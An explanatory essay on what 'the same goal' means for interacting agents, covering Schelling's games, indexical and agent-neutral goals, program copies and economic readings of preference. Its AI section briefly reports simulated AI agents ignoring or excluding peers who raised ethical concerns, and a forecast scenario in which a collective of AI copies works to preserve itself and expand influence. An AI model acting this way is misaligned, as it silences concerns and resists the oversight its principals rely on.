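# Do shared goals imply cooperation? How "goal", "preference" and "interest" are defined when agents interact

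## What does it mean to say that two agents want the same thing?

Whether agents with the same goal will cooperate, as people often expect, depends on what "the same goal" means. For philosophers and economists, an agent is anything that chooses among actions to achieve some end, so the word covers a person, a company, a government or a computer program. "The same goal" has several meanings, and the disciplines that study how agents interact (philosophy, economics, game theory, international relations and artificial intelligence research) do not agree on one.

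Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V both claimed the duchy of Milan. Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), repeats a pledge traditionally attributed to Francis: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Charles wished for Milan, and the two kings were enemies in good part because they both wanted it. *Wars with France*, an online history of the emperor's campaigns, lists four wars between them from 1521 to 1544.

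Charles may never have said these words. In *My cousin Francis and I are perfectly agreed*, O'Toole (2017) found no version of the joke with Charles as the speaker before a British review of 1853, three centuries after his time. Kant's version is older, but he offers it only as something people say about Francis. He used it to argue against philosophers who had proposed the desire for happiness as a universal practical law because everyone has it. Kant replied that each person's desire has a different object, because each wants their own welfare. These private purposes may happen to agree, but where they do not, a law telling everyone to follow the desire would produce conflict.

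Teammates want the same thing in a different way from rivals. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) describes an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz in which two teams of three people play against each other. The players can talk only over a telephone line that all six share, and they may not agree on a code beforehand. All six want to win, which is the kind of agreement Francis had with Charles. Within a team, though, the three win or lose together, and no one can gain at a teammate's expense.

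### Goals, preferences, interests and payoffs

A *goal* is what an agent is trying to bring about. This definition leaves much open, including whether a description of what Francis wanted has to mention Francis himself.

A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes. Charles preferred Milan in his own hands to Milan in French hands. A goal may be a single outcome the agent aims for, while a full ranking also covers the outcomes the agent would settle for and those it would make sacrifices to avoid. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the order matters, 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. The sizes of the numbers matter when the agent has to choose between a sure thing and a gamble.

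An *interest* is what would be good for an agent, whether or not the agent wants it. Alongside the Milan remark, Kant quotes a line from a satirical poem about a husband and wife who are set on ruining themselves: "O, marvellous harmony, what he wishes, she wishes also". The couple's preferences match perfectly, but their interests would be better served if they both wished for something else.

In game theory, a *game* is any situation in which what happens to each agent depends partly on what the others choose. To describe one, a theorist lists the players, the choices open to each, and a number, called the *payoff*, for each player at every combination of choices. The payoff is meant to include everything the player cares about, whether money, pride, pity or spite. If Charles would enjoy seeing Francis humiliated, Charles's payoff already includes that enjoyment, so the theorist should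 not add it again.

### How to read a game

Schelling borrows Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty for his example. They are on separate trains, out of touch, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. In one of his versions both men gain if they get off at the same place, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at the other. Schelling gives no numbers. These fit his description:

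| | Moriarty gets off at the next station | Moriarty rides on |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off at the next station** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes rides on** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Holmes picks a row and Moriarty picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. The cell where the row and column cross is the outcome, with Holmes's payoff listed first and Moriarty's second. If both get off at the next station, Holmes receives 2 and Moriarty 1. If they get off at different stations, both receive nothing.

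A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player would gain by switching while the others' choices stay fixed. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) recounts that John Nash put it forward in 1951 as a general solution concept for games. The top left cell is an equilibrium because Holmes's payoff drops from 2 to 0 if he alone rides on, and Moriarty's drops from 1 to 0 if he alone does. The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium. The top right is not, because Holmes would do better by riding on too, which would give him 1.

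"Equilibrium" here means that the choices are stable, and some stable outcomes are bad for everyone. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda for machines that help people and other machines to work together, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out that every strategy in a Nash equilibrium implicitly contains a correct prediction of what the others will do. Such predictions may be hard to make.

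### From pure conflict to common interest

With different numbers, the same table describes other relations between the two men. If each gets 1 when they choose the same station and 0 when they do not, they have identical preferences, and the game is one of *common interest*. (The name is standard, though it refers to the players' preferences and not to what would be good for them.) If Moriarty wins when the stations match and Holmes wins when they differ, which is closer to Conan Doyle's story, the game is one of *pure conflict*. No cell is then an equilibrium, because the loser would always rather switch stations. In the only equilibrium, each man chooses by tossing a fair coin, so the other does equally well at either station.

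Schelling treats pure conflict and pure common interest as the ends of a range, with *mixed-motive* games between them. He places a game on this range by plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. In pure conflict all the points lie on a falling line, and in a common-interest game they lie on a rising one. In a mixed-motive game, a rising line joins at least one pair of points and a falling line joins at least one other pair. Wars, strikes and negotiations are mostly mixed-motive, and so are most possible games. If two players have two choices each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

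Charles and Francis both wanted Milan, but whether they were in pure conflict depends on how they ranked the alternatives to getting it. If the only possible outcomes are Charles's rule and Francis's rule, the conflict is pure. A third possibility is that war destroys the city. In a passage O'Toole found, the French writer Louis Blanc remarked in 1862 that Charles would console himself for the loss of Milan provided Francis did not have it. If that was Charles's attitude, he ranked his own rule first, ruin second and French rule last. If Francis felt likewise, his order was the exact reverse, and the conflict is still pure. But if both men thought ruin the worst outcome, both would gain by avoiding it, and they had something to bargain about.

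Two people can rank every outcome alike and still disagree once chance is involved. Suppose one player values a good, a middling and a bad outcome at 10, 9 and 0, and the other values them at 10, 1 and 0. They must choose between the middling outcome for certain and a coin toss between the good and the bad. The toss is worth 5 on average to each of them, so the first player prefers the certain outcome and the second prefers the toss. Schelling therefore puts a game in the strictest common-interest category only if the players' payoffs, plotted against each other, fall on a straight rising line. He adds that the players must be able to see that their preferences are identical, and that no one may be in a position to extract a bribe. If one player can threaten to spoil the result unless the others pay, the game becomes a mixed one.

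### One word for many things

Writers on AI often use these terms interchangeably. Dafoe and colleagues introduce an agent's preferences as "also variously called payoffs, values, goals, desires, utility function, and reward function". The list accurately describes how researchers write. It also does little harm in context, because the passage discusses how one agent might predict what another will do, and any of the six could be the information the first agent lacks.

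Problems arise when someone compares two agents and says they want the same thing. If a desire is defined by its object, Francis and Charles had the same desire, but their payoffs were opposed. The couple in the poem also had the same desires, but would have been better off without them. A reward function is different from both a desire and a payoff. It is the score engineers use to train a system, and two systems trained on the same score can end up with different goals.

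In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write of agents that fail to cooperate "despite having the same goal", by which they mean identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents who each want a prize that only one can win don't meet this standard, because their preferences are only symmetric. They concede that few people ever meet it. Two players on one sports team both want the team to win, but each may also want to be the one who scores the winning point.

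### Three questions in one

"Do shared goals imply cooperation?" runs together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

Having the same goal could mean that two agents want the same object, rank all outcomes in the same order, or were given the same instruction. Which meaning to use is partly a matter of definition, but the choice can determine whether two agents count as sharing a goal. Francis I and Charles V both wanted Milan, so they wanted the same object, but they ranked the outcomes differently because each wanted to rule it himself.

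No definition of "the same goal" settles what agents who share a goal in that sense will achieve. Answering that takes worked games and experiments, and specialists have disagreed about even the simplest case. According to Schelling, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), dismissed games between players with coinciding preferences as trivial and treated such players as a single individual. Schelling thought this was a mistake. Each player's best choice still depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects, and for Schelling that mutual dependence is what makes something a game of strategy.

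Suppose Holmes and Moriarty get off at the same station by luck, without either thinking about the other, and both collect their prize. Dafoe and colleagues define problems of cooperation by whether agents can improve their joint welfare, and by that measure the two men have done well. Other writers require more than a good result before they call it cooperation.

It is easy to answer one of these questions and assume that you have answered another. If we say that two agents share a goal only once we have seen them working together, then shared goals imply cooperation by definition, and we learn nothing new about how agents behave.

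### Why the question matters for AI

Identical preferences are mostly an idealisation among people, but designers of AI systems can come much closer to them by copying a system and giving every copy the same instruction. Hammond and colleagues think the most likely common-interest setting in practice is a single *principal* (the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts) deploying many agents on one task. This already happens on a large scale. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic prompted around 950 agents to search a massive DNA database. In its own announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company credits its scientists with only high-level direction. The agents had a common assignment, but whether they had a common goal depends on how "goal" is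 defined.

Researchers sometimes define their terms in a way that assumes agents want the same thing. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues define an AI organization as "a group of AI agents collaborating toward a common goal". Yet in their simulated consulting firms, some agents ignored emails from agents who raised ethical concerns, or left those agents out of later conversations. The phrase "common goal" describes the task that the researchers set better than it describes what the individual agents were trying to do.

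Forecasts rely more heavily on the assumption. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, imagines 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at work inside one company. The staff come to use "Agent-4" to mean all the copies together, and the narration then does the same. A footnote defends this usage on the ground that the copies are far more uniform than any human organization, with much less internal factionalism. Much of the plot depends on that being right. If every copy cared about its own survival, then whenever computing power ran short the copies would be in the position of Francis and Charles, all wanting the same machines. *AI 2027* supposes that individual copies have no such drive, because engineers routinely shut copies down during research and resisting would get in the way of the work. The collective, however, does try to preserve itself and expand its influence.

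## Is a goal about the world or about the agent who has it?

Suppose two copies of a program each have the goal "that I keep running", but their machine can run only one program. Only one copy can get what it wants, because "I" refers to a different copy in each case. Yet anyone who read their identical code would probably conclude that they have the same goal.

Let a *world* be a complete account of how things turn out, and let *g*(world, agent) be a number for how well a world satisfies a goal when a particular agent holds it. For the goal "that I keep running", *g* is 1 if the agent is running in that world and 0 if it is not. Both copies share this function, but it ranks worlds only once an agent is specified, and each copy specifies itself. In a world where only copy 1 is running, *g*(world, copy 1) is 1 and *g*(world, copy 2) is 0. In a world where only copy 2 is running, these values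 are swapped. The copies therefore rank the two worlds in opposite orders, even though they share *g*.

A goal like this is *indexical*, a term from the study of language for expressions such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. Francis I and Charles V had an indexical goal, since each wanted Milan for himself. A goal is *agent-neutral* if changing the agent in the second slot never changes the number. For "that there be more paperclips", g is the number of paperclips whichever agent we put in, so we can drop the slot and write g(world). Two agents who share an agent-neutral goal and have no other goals must rank worlds the same way, but whether two agents who share an indexical goal do so depends on which outcomes are possible.

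### Dividing ten units

Say that Agent 1 and Agent 2 have ten units of some resource to divide, and that they may lose some of it if they quarrel. Four of the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Even split after a costly quarrel | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Agent 2 takes everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |

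If each agent wants its own share to be large, Agent 1 ranks the outcomes by the first column of numbers and Agent 2 by the second. Except in the quarrel, whatever one agent gains the other loses, so their rankings of the other outcomes are exact opposites. Their preferences are still *symmetric*, meaning that if the agents trade places, Agent 1's ranking becomes Agent 2's. If s(w) is the world w with the two shares swapped, then g(w, Agent 2) = g(s(w), Agent 1) for every w.

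If both agents want the total to be large, they rank the outcomes by the last column. They are indifferent between the three outcomes that use all ten units, and they rank the quarrel last. Their preferences are *identical*, so they have no reason to quarrel.

Once quarrels are possible, the selfish agents also have something in common, because both prefer five units to four. But their agreement is limited. If we add an outcome in which Agent 1 grabs six units and destroys the other four, a selfish Agent 1 prefers it to the even split. Agents who care about the total rank it below everything else in the table.

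Whether two agents' preferences are identical is independent of whether they are symmetric. If Agent 2 is Agent 1's devoted servant, both may want Agent 1 to have as much as possible. They then rank every outcome alike, yet their preferences are not symmetric, because trading places would leave both wanting Agent 2 to have everything. Selfish agents can also have identical rankings if their circumstances make them gain and lose together. If a rule guarantees equal shares, the only possible outcomes are five each, four each and so on, and two selfish agents will rank them the same way. Hammond and colleagues give the example of teammates who win a prize as a team or not at all. Their agreement depends on how the organisers award the prize, and would disappear if it went to the best player.

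Hammond and colleagues require identical preferences for common interest, not merely symmetric ones, and this affects how we diagnose a failure. They use *miscoordination* for failures between agents with the same objectives. They use *conflict* for cases where agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the other. So if the quarrel happens and each agent gets four units, selfish agents have had a conflict, while agents who both wanted a large total have miscoordinated. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they warn that greater capabilities may make conflict worse. Someone who mistook symmetric preferences for identical ones could therefore expect smarter agents to reduce a problem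 when they might make it worse.

### The shopper with the torn sack

Much of the philosophical work on this distinction began with beliefs. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with a torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

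Replacing "I" with "John Perry" here would leave out part of the explanation. The belief that John Perry is making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which again requires "I". Perry adds a version with mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees his own reflection, takes it for another shopper, and thinks "he is making a mess". This is a true belief about John Perry, but it would make him push his cart faster.

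Perry solves this by separating the state a believer is in from what they believe. All the well-meaning shoppers who thought "I am making a mess" were in the same state, which is why we expect each of them to look in their own cart. But each believed something about a different person. Similarly, the two copies competing for one machine are in the same state but want different things.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (*de se* is Latin for "about oneself"), Lewis (1979) extends this to desire. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Both want the world to be exactly as it is, and neither much cares which god he is. Now suppose one of them starts wanting to be the god on the tallest mountain. He now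 wants to have a certain property himself. This can't be a desire for some further fact about the world, because he already wanted every fact to be just as it is.

According to Lewis, decision theory can absorb this with very little change. We attach utilities to *centred worlds*, each of which is a world plus one designated inhabitant, instead of to worlds alone. The function g(world, agent) does the same thing. Lewis illustrates it with Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens knows he is in either the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or the Widener library, 3,000 miles away, where the way out is up. He also knows that there is a lost amnesiac in each. A world where both men go down is good for the one at Stanford, who gets out, and bad for the one at Widener, who doesn't, so a single number for that world can't capture what Lingens wants. The two amnesiacs rank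 worlds differently without being rivals, since each can get out whatever the other does.

Lewis and Perry did disagree about when two people count as having the same attitude. Both discuss Heimson, a madman who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Hume also believed that he was Hume. Lewis says that the two men believe the same thing, Hume truly and Heimson falsely, because descriptions of beliefs are meant to describe what is going on in people's heads, and here their heads match. In Perry's scheme, as Lewis presents it, a belief has two objects. One is a person paired with a property, such as Heimson and being Hume. The other is a function that takes any believer and returns the pair for that believer. Heimson and Hume share the function but have different pairs. If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that Heimson is Hume, the two of them share a pair.

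Lewis thought that Perry's scheme worked but that its extra complexity had no benefit. I think goals are hard to compare without something like it, because people use "the same goal" for both relations. Two selfish agents dividing ten units resemble Heimson and Hume, while the servant who wants Agent 1 to have everything resembles the psychiatrist. Sharing a goal guarantees identical preferences only in the servant's case.

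### Common aims and separate ones

Moral philosophers drew a similar distinction when asking what people have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces it to Thomas Nagel's work in 1970 and to Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" in 1984. Suppose you have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If the reason is simply that the call would make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, and you have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. The reason is agent-relative if it depends on her being your friend, and then you don't have as much reason to phone the stranger.

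Nagel's test is to state the reason as a general principle about any person p and check whether the principle's condition mentions p. The reason is agent-relative if it does, as in "If an act will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote it", and agent-neutral if it doesn't, as in "If an act will make someone happy, p has reason to promote it". The variable p plays the same role as the second slot in g.

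Parfit calls a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Egoism is agent-relative because it tells each person to promote their own welfare, so perfect egoists would all accept the same theory but each pursue a different aim. The version of utilitarianism that tells everyone to promote welfare, no matter whose it is, is agent-neutral. Nagel and Parfit were writing about what people have reason to do, which may differ from what they try to do, but the same distinction applies to goals.

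An agent-relative aim need not be selfish. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* gives the example of a duty to care for one's family. I must care for mine and you must care for yours, so we have distinct aims. Two parents who each want the last place at a school for their own child can conflict just as two selfish agents can, although neither wants anything for themselves.

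People with a common aim don't always have reason to do the same things because, as Parfit points out, they may be in different causal positions. If two people both want to put out a fire and only one can reach the hose, only that person has a reason to pick it up. Parfit sets this kind of relativity aside as irrelevant because it applies to every reason. But since agents with the same goal can be in different causal positions, different behaviour is poor evidence that their goals differ.

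### Two copies of one program

Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, applies the distinction to software. The paper counts an agent as optimising a utility function if it pushes its environment towards states to which the function gives higher values. If two copies of an agent with a goal like "gain resources" share an environment, they will push it towards different states. By this definition, they are optimising different utility functions even though their source code is the same.

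In a comment on the post, Robert Miles traces the difference to the word "I". Both programs contain the instruction to maximise "the resources that I have control over", but "I" refers to a different agent in each. The part of the code that looks like a utility function can't assign a number to a state of the world until someone specifies the agent, so it isn't yet a utility function. Another commenter, Vaniver, compares the copies to clones, Alice and Bob, who each want dollars in their own wallet and end up fighting over them. Vaniver accepts the argument but is unsure how far it extends, doubting that such conflicts could arise without some reference to the agent like this one.

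Chris van Merwijk thinks it extends to almost all possible agents. On this view, two identical worms would have different utility functions just because they are in different places, without any explicit reference to themselves. A commenter called philh objects that, by Skalse's definition, the worms would be optimising the same function through different actions. I think either could be right, depending on the worm. The two are pushing towards different states if each worm's movements tend to keep that worm moist, but towards the same state if their movements tend to loosen the soil wherever it is hard.

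Van Merwijk has better support for denying that an agent needs an explicit "I". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, complains that many readers wrongly took him to be arguing for a mental version of the word. When he sees a mug of beer on the table, he learns about the mug and also learns that there is a beer in front of him, but he needs no mental "I" to represent the second fact. "We all scratch our different backs in the same way", he writes. The same movement brings relief to whichever animal makes it, so one design can serve millions of animals. This doesn't support van Merwijk's broader conjecture that two agents could share a utility function only if they had a very complex and specific model of the world.

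Linda Linsefors offers what she calls an even simpler example. A *reward learner* is a program that acts to maximise a numerical signal it receives. Two copies of a reward learner will each maximise their own signal, and these are two different things in the physical world. (Whether training really gives a system the goal of getting reward is a separate, empirical question.)

The most serious challenge came from a commenter called cousin_it, who thought only agents who "aren't very smart" would stay in this position. A very smart agent would rewrite itself at startup, before observing anything that told it which copy it was, to maximize a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish utilities. Each copy's weight would be the agent's prior probability of being that copy.

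In the ten-unit example, suppose Agent 1 gets x units and Agent 2 gets y. An agent that thinks it equally likely to be either would adopt ½x + ½y, which ranks outcomes the same way as the total, so the two selfish agents would turn into the agents who had nothing to quarrel about. Their preferences would also be identical if they both used the same unequal weights. If both copies started out 75% confident of being Agent 1, they would adopt ¾x + ¼y and both would want Agent 1 to have all ten units, even though the one that turned out to be Agent 2 would get nothing.

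A commenter on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, an essay on how one might design a selfish agent, describes a case in which an egoist has a reason to become some other kind of agent before it is copied. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, with an even chance of being either copy, you expect ½ a unit from the first option and 1 unit from the second, so you hope the chooser will be generous. But if the chooser is still an egoist, it will compare 1 unit with nothing and take the 1. Armstrong (2011), who developed a decision theory for agents uncertain which of several agents they are, likewise found that their decisions depend on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another.

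Skalse agreed that copies might make such a deal. Agents with different preferences have an incentive to cooperate whenever they would lose less by enforcing cooperation than by fighting, and adopting a shared utility function might be a very efficient way to enforce it. They might do this through *acausal trade*, a bargain between agents who cannot communicate but can each predict what the other would do in return. But Skalse said this applies to any agents with different preferences, whether or not they share source code. By the same argument, very intelligent agents with different utility functions would be unlikely to exist at all.

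In reply, cousin_it said that copies are a special case. They reason identically before they observe anything, so the arrangement "barely feels like trade at all", whereas no one yet knew how to formalise acausal trade between agents with different code. I think this difference answers Skalse's comparison, but it doesn't refute the original argument. Copies with indexical goals may have a good reason to replace those goals, but only because the goals would otherwise bring them into conflict.

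The reason also depends on timing and ability. Van Merwijk noted that an agent might be unable to change its code until after it had made observations, for instance if it needed an external device to do so. It might also not know that it had copies. Many plausible designs would need a significant change in architecture to adopt a new utility function. For example, two human sociopaths could not start caring about a weighted average of their welfare without substantial changes to their brains. In response, cousin_it conceded that the proposal was mostly about idealised agents, which choose their whole policy in advance and never revise it after learning about their own position.

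### Can a name replace "I"?

We could try to avoid the trouble indexical goals cause by rewriting "that I have it" as "that Agent 1 has it". With Agent 1 in the second slot, g(world, Agent 1) is an ordinary ranking of worlds, which Agent 2 or anyone else could adopt. Game theorists do this whenever they write a payoff table. We can see from the columns of the ten-unit table that the agents disagree, without needing the word "I", so the rewriting loses nothing for checking whether preferences are identical.

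Stating each goal with the agent's name hides what the agents have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a version of this problem for Philip Pettit's definition, on which a reason is agent-relative if we cannot state it fully without a pronoun that refers back to the agent. If reasons are simply facts, and someone with the initials MR says "a beer now would make me happy", we can state the same fact without a pronoun by giving the initials and the exact time. By that method, every reason would be agent-neutral. The encyclopedia's remedy is to look at the general principle behind the reason, as Nagel did. Likewise, "Agent 1 wants Agent 1 to have the units" and "Agent 2 wants Agent 2 to have the units" look like unrelated goals until we notice that each agent wants the units for itself.

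The rewriting also leaves out which agent the agent itself is, and it needs to know this in order to act. Agent 1 can want Agent 1 to have the units and still do nothing about it, or hand them to the wrong party, if it doesn't know that it is Agent 1. Replacing the name with a description is worse, because a description can fit the wrong agent, or several. Lewis borrows an example from W. V. Quine, in which a cat chased by a dog wants to get onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain a cat just like this one on a roof just like this one, and another such cat in the dog's jaws. The cat would welcome such a world only if it were the one on the roof, and a description that fits both cats can't settle which one it is.

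Still, using a name or description in a goal can keep it stable. One of the designs in Dai's essay is an agent whose utility function contains a detailed description of that agent from the moment of its creation. This agent has stable goals, though Dai doubts that humans work this way, since we are not born with descriptions of ourselves in our brains. Dai's other two designs are an agent that cares about its own perceptions, and one that starts out caring about everyone and then stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observations. Both would have much the same reason to modify themselves as the egoist who is about to be copied.

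As long as there is only one Agent 1, and it knows who it is, its behavior can't show us whether its goal is "that I have the units" or "that Agent 1 has the units". Copying it would reveal the difference, because a copy with the first goal would compete with the original for the units, while a copy with the second would try to get them for the original, provided the name "Agent 1" still referred only to the original. If the goal instead contained a description that fitted both, such as "the program with this source code", we couldn't predict what either agent would do about a unit that only one of them could have unless we knew how the program handled a description with two matches.

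## How do economists separate preferences, interests and goals?

A payoff table makes it easy to check whether agents rank outcomes the same way, but we first have to decide what its numbers measure. If two people are playing for money, the numbers could be the dollars each would receive, how much the result would benefit each of them, or how much each wants it, counting everything they care about. The players may share a goal by one of these measures and not by another. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about which measure "preference" should refer to.

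### One game in dollars and in payoffs

Much of the argument concerns the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story behind the name, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess they do worse than if both had stayed silent. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, uses a version in which Adam and Eve each choose between a friendly action, Dove, and a hostile one, Hawk. Suppose the numbers are dollars:

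| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays Dove** | $3, $3 | $1, $4 |
| **Adam plays Hawk** | $4, $1 | $2, $2 |

If Eve plays Dove, Adam gets $4 by playing Hawk and $3 by playing Dove. If she plays Hawk, he gets $2 by playing Hawk and $1 by playing Dove. Hawk earns him a dollar more in both cases, so game theorists say it *dominates* Dove. The same is true for Eve. If both care only about their own money, they both play Hawk and get $2 each, when they could have had $3 each by both playing Dove. In this table, a player who switches from Hawk to Dove always loses $1, and the other player gains $2.

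Now let each player value a dollar in the other's pocket at *a* times a dollar in their own. Switching to Dove then costs 1 and brings in 2*a*, so Dove is the better choice whenever *a* is more than ½. If *a* is only ¼, the players do care about each other but still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 3.75 if both play Dove, but could get 4.25 by switching to Hawk. If *a* is 1, each player's payoff is the total number of dollars:

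| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays Dove** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| **Adam plays Hawk** | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |

The dollar payoffs are the same as before, but this is a common-interest game, and Dove now dominates Hawk. Adam and Eve don't need identical preferences to escape the dilemma. If *a* were ¾, both would still play Dove, even though each would rather be the one who gets $4 than the one who gets $1.

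The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut had names for these two kinds of table. The *given matrix* shows how each outcome affects each person directly. The *effective matrix* contains the values people act on after taking other considerations into account, such as how the other person fares. Kelley and Thibaut called the step from the first to the second a *transformation*, and concern for the total is only one example. Here are four things that Adam and Eve might both want, with Adam's payoff first in each pair:

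| What each player wants | Both Dove | Only Adam plays Dove | Only Eve plays Dove | Both Hawk | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most money for themselves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| The largest total | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | Common interest |
| The largest lead over the other | 0, 0 | −3, 3 | 3, −3 | 0, 0 | Pure conflict |
| The smallest gap between them | 0, 0 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 0, 0 | Common interest |

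In every row, someone could say that Adam and Eve have the same goal, but their preferences are identical only in the second and fourth rows. In the other two, their preferences are symmetric. Players who want to finish ahead have nothing to cooperate about, although in the given matrix each would earn an extra dollar if both cooperated. Players who want equality have identical preferences but don't mind whether they get $3 each or $2 each, so they may well end up with $2.

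Concern for others can also create a dilemma where selfish people would have none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all be less successful than if they had not pursued them individually. Suppose Adam and Eve have $2 each, and each can give up the $2 to give the other $1. Selfish players would keep their money. But if Adam cares only about how much Eve has, he will give, because that leaves her a dollar richer whatever she does. If Eve feels the same way about him, they both give and end up with $1 each, although both would prefer the outcome where they each keep $2.

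### What choices reveal

Early utility theorists treated utility as something measurable, such as pleasure minus pain. Peter Hammond's *Rationality in Economics* describes how their successors gave this up. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on rankings alone. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further. He started from what people buy and asked when their purchases are consistent with maximising some ranking, an approach that became known as *revealed preference*. Hammond thinks it left economists with a much weaker idea of rationality, which requires people to be consistent but lets them rank outcomes in almost any order.

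Ken Binmore, a game theorist, applies the idea to payoffs. To fill in Adam's payoffs, he asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If the answer is Hawk, we give Adam a larger payoff for playing Hawk against Dove than for playing Dove against Dove. We then ask the same question about Eve choosing Hawk. In a passage that Lehtinen quotes, Binmore calls it "nonsense" to say that Adam chooses Hawk because its utility is greater, since we made the utility greater because we were told he would choose Hawk.

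On this reading, Adam's concern for Eve affects his payoffs only if it affects what he would choose. If he would play Dove whatever Eve did, his payoffs for Dove are higher by definition, and he is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. His payoffs would be the same whether he acted from affection or duty.

Lehtinen objects that the choices players make in a game cannot define the payoffs of that same game. Adam chooses a row, and Eve's choice determines the cell within it. He therefore never chooses between "both play Dove" and "both play Hawk", yet the game is a dilemma only because he prefers the first. An observer also sees only the outcome the players reach, which doesn't directly show how they rank the others. If the players' choices defined their payoffs, the theory would have nothing left to predict.

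Binmore avoids some of this by asking about simpler decisions, in which Adam already knows Eve's move. Lehtinen replies that these decisions differ from the game, and that if we may consult choices the players don't face, we should also admit that they would pick "both play Dove" over "both play Hawk" if offered that choice. Lehtinen still agrees with Binmore that someone in a true Prisoner's Dilemma should choose Hawk, and that if they choose Dove, the payoff table must be missing something that mattered to them. But Lehtinen argues that players should choose Hawk because it gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, whereas Binmore makes it a matter of definition.

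Choices also depend on beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly believes that it is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, so we can't tell what either prefers without knowing what he believes. Johanna Thoma, who defends a version of revealed preference, would describe Tony as choosing only among the restaurants he thinks are open. This gets his preferences right, but it requires us to know about his mental states, which Samuelson's approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

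### What would be good for the player

A second reading equates what people prefer with what makes them better off. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) criticized economists for moving between this reading and the first, that people prefer what they choose. Both readings sound natural, but anyone who accepts both will conclude, without any evidence about how people behave, that people always choose what is better for them. According to the online essay *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen took Francis Edgeworth as a clear exponent of the narrow theory. Edgeworth's starting point for economics was that self-interest alone moves people to act.

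Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, you have *sympathy*, and helping them also relieves your own distress. If you feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you have a *commitment*. When preference means personal benefit, sympathy counts as a preference because other people's good fortune makes your life better, but commitment doesn't, because acting on it may leave you worse off than another choice would.

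People also want things that have nothing to do with their own welfare. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, gives the example of a voter who wants the Republicans to win the Senate but correctly believes that the result won't affect her. And people sometimes choose what is bad for them. Hammond describes a teenager who would most like to smoke for a few years and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to smoke indefinitely. Once addicted, the smoker prefers to continue. Their choice reveals that preference, but it doesn't prove that continuing is better for them. Hammond treats the teenager before and after addiction as, in effect, two players with different tastes.

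### Everything the player thinks relevant

Hausman argues for a third reading, in which preferences are *total subjective comparative evaluations*. They are comparative because they rank alternatives, subjective because they depend on how the person understands those alternatives, and total because they cover everything the person considers relevant to the choice. In everyday speech, someone might say, "I'd prefer to stay in bed, but I promised to help you move." If they then get up, they prefer getting up in Hausman's sense, because the promise helped determine their ranking.

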